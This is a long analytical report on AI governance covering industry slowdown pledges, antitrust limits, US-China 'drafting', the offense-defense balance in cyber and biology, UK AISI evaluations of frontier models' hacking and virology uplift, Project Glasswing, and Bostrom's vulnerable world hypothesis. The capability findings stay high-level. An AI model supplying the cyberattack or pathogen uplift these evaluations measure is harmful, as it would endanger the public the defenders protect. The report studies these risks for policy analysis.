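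On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow capabilities development until safety research could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. An industry with many developers could not have responded that quickly, which supports the view that a few developers can coordinate more easily than many. But endorsing a slowdown is easy, and none of the four had promised to stop at a particular point.

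A binding deal between the companies could also break the law. Competitors who agree to produce less normally risk prosecution as a cartel, whatever their motives. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had published legal advice on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

Anthropic then went beyond an endorsement when Amodei announced on November 30, in a second essay, that the company would delay the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied that an incident had caused the delay and said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety before starting. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research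 continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and Amodei said the delay could be extended if security was not good enough by January.

This delay is better evidence than the summer pauses that a company can voluntarily slow down while its rivals keep working, but it is only one delay of about six weeks by one leading company. Within hours, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman responded with a different proposal, which was to set flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. UA.News does not report any matching delay by OpenAI.

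Amodei argued that voluntary restraint would not be enough and that only a law would get everyone to comply. He proposed five principles for federal legislation, including risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory audits, and independent evaluators with the same access as employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other two as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's work most directly supports the independent evaluators, because they would let rivals discover sooner that a company had broken its word.

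Critics have warned that such intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. In the University of Chicago's account, Bueno de Mesquita offered a less cynical reading of the companies' motives, suggesting that a firm may want rules for everyone because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both can be true. If audits cost too much for smaller developers, the rules would leave fewer competitors, which would lower the risk in most of these models but add to the worry about concentrated power.

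An American law would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that others have already proved, or use leaked and published ideas. The article calls this dependence "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. Chinese developers would therefore also slow down to some extent if American ones did.

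The article predicts that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes many times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, for example, a company that gives up half its computing power falls back by only about a third of a step. The lead of six or seven months between countries is also close to the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. But the leading American companies are much closer to one another, so one that stopped for six months could easily lose its place to a domestic rival.

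ChinaTalk also considers a policy in which American companies keep building at the same speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. According to ChinaTalk, this would preserve or even widen the American lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would increase secrecy about the most capable systems. Outsiders would fall further behind the staff of a few companies, which is one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues thought could make a coup possible. Rivals would also take longer to notice that one company had sped up, so they would find it harder to trust each other enough to slow down, unless evaluators inside the companies were free to report what they saw.

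## Whether attack or defense gains more when AI spreads

Keeping the best models inside a few companies also keeps them from the people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids. Advocates of decentralization expect wide access to help these defenders more than it helps attackers, since far more people want to prevent a disaster than to cause one. Altman made this argument in his answer about Dr. Evil.

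Having more people on the defending side helps only if three premises hold:

1. Defenders get tools about as good as the attackers' tools.
2. They can act on what the tools tell them before an attack succeeds.
3. If an attack does succeed, they can contain or undo the damage.

Publishing a model's weights directly supports only the first premise. That support may be strong, because a bank or a government can run many more copies of the model than a criminal can. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that the side with the better model doesn't always win. Even a very capable protein-structure prediction system might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker system.

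The offense-defense balance is how much easier it is to attack with a technology than to defend against it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings people have given the phrase, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of each side's work. It suggests that a verdict on which side is ahead would not be very useful. For the dispute over decentralization, the current balance matters less than whether attackers or defenders gain more when more people get access to AI.

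### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Some scholars of war express the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio, such as 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that this assumes $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which need not be true. In their example, half a border wall protects a country very little because invaders can go around the end, so doubling the spending to finish the wall much more than doubles the protection.

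Cheap AI has much the same effect as a bigger budget, since both sides can do more work for the same money. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled this for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. They assumed that:

- The software has *N* flaws, and nobody adds new ones.
- The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D* of them at random, with no connection between the two searches.
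- Any flaw the defender finds is useless to the attacker.

The defender misses any given flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker ends up with *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days on average. The middle column of this table shows the result when the software has ten flaws and both sides work equally hard. The last column shows a variation on their model in which the defender fixes only 30% of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

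| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, if the defender fixes everything it finds | Flaws the attacker can use, if the defender fixes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.0 |

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same number. If each finds one, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker nearly always has a flaw to use. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker until each has found five. After that, the defender already knows about most of the flaws the attacker finds, and once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has nothing to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole front.

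The pattern held when they made reasonable changes to their assumptions. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, for example, the defender does better. But the last column shows that if the defender fixes in time less than half of the flaws it finds, the turning point disappears and every joint increase in effort helps the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related criticism that the result assumes companies will invest in defense. A company that spends nothing while attackers get better tools will become easier to attack.

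Attackers can also keep gaining indefinitely as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, on average two missiles get through when 10 are fired and 20 when 100 are fired. The ship could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that no missile could pass, but the interceptors would start hitting one another long before then.

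Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, but their general conditions suggest why defending against them is hard. Defense wins at high levels of investment if full protection at any one point stops an attack there and the defender has the resources to protect every point. A software program has a finite number of flaws, and a fix usually closes one for good. But nobody has a reliable treatment for every possible pathogen or could stockpile one for each. Defenses that work without identifying the pathogen, such as filtering indoor air, come closer to meeting the conditions because one measure protects against many diseases.

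### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a model or a research result gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge, but they may not be equally able to use it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy did not work. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile.

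Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the lessons of software flaws apply to AI. They thought that how much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether those attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. In an AI release, scientific insights help near-experts, code helps people with less skill, and weights help those who could not afford the training. An AGI could greatly widen this zone by supplying the skill people lack.

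Publication helps defenders most if they learn something new from it, many people will then work on a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution can easily reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws largely meet all four conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers would quite likely have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch helps them little.

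Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Publishing knowledge that makes such a pathogen easier to produce helps attackers but does little for defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this could be different if scientists could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time. They are distinguishing problems that are easy to fix from those that are not, and the same distinction separates software from door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key. To fix this, every affected building would have had to change its locks by hand.

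Shevlane and Dafoe considered much of AI misuse closer to exploiting flaws in locks than flaws in software, which are easier to patch, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognize one another by voice. A patch can't remove that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

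They also rejected the argument that a developer may as well publish because someone else soon will, and thought researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is a reasonable ethical standard, but a developer predicting the effect of its own release still has to consider what others will do. They analyzed only the intentional misuse of published research, not the economic benefits of openness or the scrutiny it brings to AI companies.

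### Cyberattacks and pathogens compared

The two dangers differ in ways that affect whether defenders can act in time and repair the damage:

| | Cyberattack | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Minutes to days | Weeks to months, as infection spreads |
| Detection | Sabotage is usually obvious, though spies can hide for months | Early cases may resemble ordinary illness, and people can infect others before they feel ill |
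| Countermeasures | A patch, often within weeks | Perhaps a vaccine within a year, and for some pathogens nothing |
| Attribution | Difficult, though governments often name a culprit | Difficult, and investigators may not know whether anyone caused the outbreak |
| Reversibility | Backups restore most systems, but not leaked secrets or lives | Deaths are permanent, and the disease may never go away |

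Pathogens favor defense only by spreading slowly enough to give governments time to respond, but Covid-19 showed how little governments can do with that time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Mass vaccination began in December, after more than 1.5 million recorded deaths. Testing, manufacturing and delivery took up most of the year, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved little time unless it also shortened those stages.

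The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers within a few days, including many in English hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. A security researcher found a way to stop most of the spread on the first day, and the hospitals were soon working normally again. A single patch protects everyone who installs it at almost no extra cost per person, whereas each vaccinated person needs a dose that somebody has to make and deliver. Having many defenders therefore helps more in software than against disease.

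Attribution matters because people who expect punishment may not attack. The American government publicly blamed North Korea seven months after the WannaCry cyberattack, but the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory accident, so someone who deliberately started a similar epidemic might hope that nobody would look for an attacker.

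The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favors attackers and that AI may tilt the balance further toward them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the best models are no longer challenged by its biology questions, on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write workable plans for one kind of difficult virology. AISI notes that knowledge is far from enough to replace an expert's help in the laboratory, and turning a written plan into a weapon would take further work.

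### What the cyber evaluations found

AISI measures AI progress in hacking by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), its estimate of how long this task length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which AISI thought would take experts at least eight hours, so the tests can no longer measure its limit.

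AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also beat a second network, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the first network's attack in 3 of 10. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models started with access to them, so AISI declined to predict how the models would do against defended systems in the real world.

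The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (2026) reports two other tests that suggest defenses still matter. The security firm Ensign InfoSecurity found that all ten frontier models it tested could break into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. Another firm, Horizon3, tested 21 models and found that they fell for decoys, such as files of fake passwords, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Security firms have a commercial interest in such findings, and developers could train later models to recognize decoys. But decoys are cheap, and defenders can use them without advanced AI.

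Evidence from outside the laboratory was mixed in autumn 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November Google said it had found criminals using AI to discover and exploit software flaws with no human involvement, the first such case its threat analysts had identified. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that attackers were also using several open-source AI frameworks, so open tools were helping attackers too. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli article on the same Google report, the number of flaws that attackers exploited nearly doubled between January and August. This is worrying, but the figure counts flaws rather than victims and doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused.

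The British defense think tank RUSI cites a more hopeful precedent. In the 2000s people worried about user-friendly hacking programs such as Metasploit, but serious defenders adopted them for their own testing, and they became standard equipment for everyone. On this view, the danger is greatest before defenders have adapted.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to shorten that dangerous period. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within weeks the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude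 model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Anthropic expected more patches soon because the usual 90 days for repairs had not passed, but it said the maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

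The backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, analysed Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software. On November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. Since early September it had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports on their software.

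The ledger probably understates the repairs. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and the ledger leaves out the fixes partners made to their own products. Mozilla made more fixes to a single version of Firefox than the whole ledger lists, which suggests that staff and money for repairs matter more than access to the model. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, or the flaws may have been of little use to anyone, and the count is not enough to tell which.

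Linux maintainers have the same problem. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. These duplicates are evidence for the overlap in discoveries that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought would help defenders. But an attacker with similar tools would also find those flaws, so the overlap protects people only once someone has fixed them.

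IBM and Red Hat have shown that a well-funded team can get further. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used software libraries, and adapted the fixes to older versions that companies still run. They did not name the libraries or say how serious the flaws were, so outsiders cannot check the gain. Other users have to wait for the public release of each fix.

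Defenders also cannot hand their work to AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose argument Martin reported, pointed out that an attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and usually loses little when it fails. A defending program works on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business, so a person has to approve each action and answer for it. An official at GCHQ, the Centre's parent intelligence agency, said in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* that the biggest emerging risk is a divide between organizations that can adopt AI for defense and those that cannot. Much of the equipment that runs utilities and transport is so old that its designers did not consider security.

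Defenders' head start helps only until attackers get similar models. When Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. Access on that scale would be hard to keep from attackers. If each participant had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be 0.2% with 200 participants and 86% with 200,000. A company could still close a stolen account, which is not possible with published weights because nobody can recall them.

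Defender-first access is a compromise between the two camps. It spreads a capability much more widely than secrecy does, and it gives defenders time that releasing the capability to everyone at once would not. But it also lets one company decide who counts as a defender, a kind of power that advocates of decentralization distrust.

### Where the premises hold

The advocates are probably right about software whose owners can repair it quickly and update every user automatically, as browser makers and large cloud companies do. Their case is weaker for volunteer projects, old industrial equipment and organizations without security staff, where wider access to AI currently uncovers flaws faster than anyone fixes them. This could change if AI takes over more of the repairs. Anthropic said in May that customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly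 because companies were fixing their own code. But Chismon considers safe automatic defense an unsolved problem, so the half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favors defense may still be years away for these organizations.

On present evidence, the premises are false for pathogens without a quick countermeasure. Defenders with the same AI as an attacker would still need factories, clinical trials and public cooperation, and they could not bring back people who had already died. This evidence is mostly about how diseases and vaccines work, since nobody has observed an AI-assisted epidemic. Better air filtration, earlier detection and faster manufacturing could improve defenders' odds, but only if they were in place before the capability spread.

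It is unknown whether attackers or defenders gain more when AI imitates people. Banks can stop identifying customers by voice, but families and voters would find it harder to change how they decide whom to trust. It is also unknown how much AGI would change any of these answers, because the tests of 2025 and 2026 measured weaker systems. An AGI that could reliably test and install patches might remove the bottleneck in software, but it would do less to shorten the time researchers must watch volunteers for a vaccine's side effects.

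The biological case matters more for catastrophic risk, because most cyberattacks fall far short of civilizational harm. Someone deciding whether to publish a general model also cannot judge the two domains separately. The same weights that help a hospital find flaws in its software can help someone else misuse biology, unless the developer has managed to keep that knowledge out.

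## The vulnerable world hypothesis, or when one actor is enough for disaster

Even if wider access to AI helps defenders more often than attackers, one successful attack could outweigh everything the defenders gain. Bostrom raised this problem in his 2017 paper on openness, and two years later he made it the basis of a general argument about technology.

### From a cheap organism to a black ball

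In the 2017 example, engineering a microorganism that devastates the natural environment becomes cheap, but protecting against its release remains far too expensive. Bostrom expected that in a multipolar world somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, in a war, as blackmail or out of a wish to destroy. The chance of avoiding this would fall as more independent actors had the technology. He thought the same could happen with cyberweapons, drones or something a superintelligent AI invents.

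He concluded that it may be safer if an institution emerges that can coordinate the whole world (a singleton), and that this may be easier if only a few actors have advanced AI at first. He was not arguing for rule by a few people, since a singleton could reflect the wishes of billions. In his view, openness about AI makes both a singleton and a small group's capture of the future less likely, so it reduces a possible protection along with a danger.

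Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

His main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling some of them why, and that would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would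 have guessed the reason and foreign scientists would have made the same discovery. By the time the government confiscated glass and batteries, many cities would already have been destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

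- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Nobody can reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

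He describes four ways in which a technology could exploit this condition:

| Bostrom's label | How devastation happens | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | "Easy nukes", as in the Szilard story |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do it | "Safe first strike", in which a country can destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them |
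| Type-2b | A great many people gain from a slightly harmful act, and the total harm is enormous | "Worse global warming", in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| Type-0 | People use a new technology with ordinary care, but it has a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts converting the planet into an exotic form of matter |

The danger from small groups depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produces a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. Accidents are also a concern, since experts sometimes miscalculate. American scientists expected a 1954 bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons of TNT, but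 it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

Advanced AI could fit several rows of the table. Bostrom placed the race to build superintelligence among the dangers that come from powerful actors' incentives. An AGI that designs pathogens for anyone who asks would be closer to "easy nukes". A developer that believes its system is safe could also cause a strangelet-type accident. Bostrom noted that one actor's caution does little good if many incautious actors follow.

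### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considered four ways to protect a vulnerable world and thought two of them could help only a little. In his view, stopping all technological development would hardly be realistic, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But he favoured slowing especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Changing people's motives would also do little to reduce the risk from small groups. Suppose 10,000 people would use a destructive technology, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is unknown but lies between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers to 5,000 would remove the danger only if devastation takes more than 5,000 of them, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom roughly estimated that halving the "apocalyptic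 residual", his term for the people who would cause such destruction, would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

One of the two remaining remedies is extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software screens the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch police. He estimated that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global income if it cost about $140 per person per year.

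The other remedy is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. It would deal with "safe first strike" by forbidding all states to use the technology destructively. Some dangers would require both remedies. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom compared such a state, even one that refused because it valued privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

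He doubted that governments could wait for the danger to appear before building these powers. A laboratory might publish a result, and within days a blogger might explain how to use it for mass murder. International agreements take far longer. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades without eliminating their nuclear weapons, although governments did solve ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. He suggested that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused.

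Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declined to say whether the remedies would be good overall. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complained that critics often misread Bostrom, and that he called mass surveillance necessary only for something like the pathogen that kills billions. That was the specific case he gave, but he also wrote that a *general* ability to survive such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

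### How the most optimistic misjudgment decides

One actor can cause a disaster without intending to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on its own judgment, the group will act too often, because the actor who most overestimates the benefits makes the decision. For example, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many others could have brought them in but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

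Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to release it has a probability *p* of wrongly believing the opposite. If *N* developers make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 5%, the chance of release is 5% with one developer, about 40% with ten, and about 92% with fifty, even though the developers are equally careful in all three cases. The LessWrong commenter who argued in 2010 that the hastiest group would decide had the same worry, but the unilateralist's curse applies even if nobody is hasty or selfish.

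The curse is worst for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

Developers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten rely on the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken release is 5%, the same as for one developer. If they think alike half of the time and independently the rest, the chance is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 23%. AI companies read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so 40% is probably too high for ten companies that each err 5% of the time. But shared methods can also raise each company's error rate. If every company uses a safety test that misses the same flaw, each may be wrong half of the time, and their agreement is no evidence that the model is safe.

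Discussion helps because the more accurate majority can correct the optimist. If ten developers with independent judgments vote and a release needs a majority, at least six must be wrong to approve a harmful one. The chance of that is about 1 in 360,000. If they all share the same judgment half of the time, the chance rises to about 2.5%. Correlated judgments therefore make voting less useful, though they also make the unilateralist's curse milder.

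Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the people who could take the step can't always discuss it first. They may not know who the others are, and sometimes the discussion would spread the dangerous information, which was Szilard's dilemma. Even fully informed people may disagree.

An actor can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and if nobody else acts, the others probably think the step is harmful. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to scientists deciding whether to write a risky paper. Suppose there are 15 scientists, each has a 75% chance of judging correctly whether the paper would do good, and good and bad papers are equally likely. If they all allow for one another's silence, a scientist who likes the idea should write the paper only about 15% of the time. The model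 then gives these results:

| How the scientists decide | Chance that a harmful paper appears | Chance that a useful paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgment | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning by individuals cuts the risk by more than half, but a vote cuts it far more. The post also cites evidence that companies bidding in federal auctions behave as if they understand a similar problem, that the highest bidder tends to overpay. These companies have a strong reason to learn this because they lose their own money when they overpay. A developer that releases a harmful model may have less reason to learn, since most of the harm may fall on other people.

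The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a beneficial step, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. Under the proposal to have three governments each hold part of the key to an AGI, they would block 14% of the good uses if each wrongly refused 5% of the time, independently of the others. That may be acceptable, since governments can reverse a refusal a month later.

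### Whether history favours the lone actor

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the bias disappears. They conceded it was "not at all clear" that following this principle throughout history would have done more good than harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the same forum, builds on that concession. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The essay argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule against it would mostly slow progress. It makes an exception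 for areas such as weapons technology, where, in its view, people already understand the potential harms.

A list of heroes is weak evidence because people remember the lone actors who turned out to be right. Some of the examples also involve disagreement about values, which the curse does not cover. Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals, not just different estimates of the consequences. But the essay is right that a general suspicion of people who act alone would be harmful, and the benefits of past dissent came partly from ideas that the dissenters' opponents would have voted down.

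Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that the curse matters most where no institution will catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Society can likewise benefit from entrepreneurs whose ideas mostly fail. Armstrong thought mistakes were likely to go uncaught in three cases: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fit all three. This is a good reason to be cautious about AGI in particular, and to build institutions that test models before release. With such institutions in place, a developer could safely be more adventurous.

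### From a vulnerable world to a central AGI project

Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology in general. To get from there to the conclusion that one central project should develop AGI, three more premises are necessary:

1. Wide access to AGI would give many people the means to devastate civilization.
2. Central control would prevent this or usefully delay it.
3. Whoever had central control would not be a comparable danger.

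### Whether wide access hands out the means of devastation

The risk from access depends heavily on how rare the apocalyptic residual is. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. At one in a million, a random group of 1,000 users has a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of a million users has a 63% chance. If one person is enough to cause a disaster, the number of good people hardly matters unless they can stop the attack. Altman's reply to the question about Dr. Evil, that most people are good, therefore does not address this risk.

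Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objected that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a billion does, the chance that a group of users includes such a person is 0.1% for a million users and about 10% for 100 million. Nobody can measure the true rate, but it is unlikely to be zero, because Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Both failed despite their motivation, though an AGI might supply some of the skill they lacked.

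Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is moving toward a world in which small groups can easily cause mass destruction. Nuclear history supports him, since more than seventy years after Hiroshima no terrorist group was believed to have had a nuclear weapon. Biology supports him less, because the tools have become cheaper and the main ingredient of a biological weapon can copy itself. Brewer also questioned whether people must assume that technological development will continue. This does not refute Bostrom, whose definition is conditional on continued development, but it does mean that slowing particular technologies is an alternative to policing everyone who could use them.

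The calculation about halving the number of attackers also shows that centralization would greatly reduce misuse only if it left a small fraction of potential attackers with access. Suppose 10,000 people would attack if they could, and the number needed for a disaster is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range from 1 to 10,000. Leaving only 10 of them with access would remove about 75% of the danger, but leaving 5,000 would remove only about 7.5%. Merging ten AI companies into five would do little to reduce misuse if the companies all sell to the public. Keeping the weights of a dangerous model off the internet could do a lot, unless determined attackers are much better than other people at getting access.

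Bostrom suggested something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine. AI companies that offer models through their own servers already work roughly this way, because they can refuse requests and close accounts. Millions of people can use these models without possessing them. But if several companies offer equally dangerous systems, the least careful one determines how much protection there is, just as the most optimistic developer decides whether a system is released.

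### Whether central control would prevent or delay it

Secrecy alone is unlikely to hold for long. Bostrom described censorship as a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what one group conceals. In the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, the mechanism was pieced together and published by the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without proper scrutiny. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Without espionage, it would have needed only another year or two.

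Control of materials lasted much longer. By 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Published weights resemble the knowledge of how to build the bomb, since anyone can copy them, while the computing clusters that train frontier models resemble the enrichment plants. Central control of AGI could therefore last for years if training still needs enormous clusters and nobody steals the weights, but it would weaken as hardware and algorithms improved.

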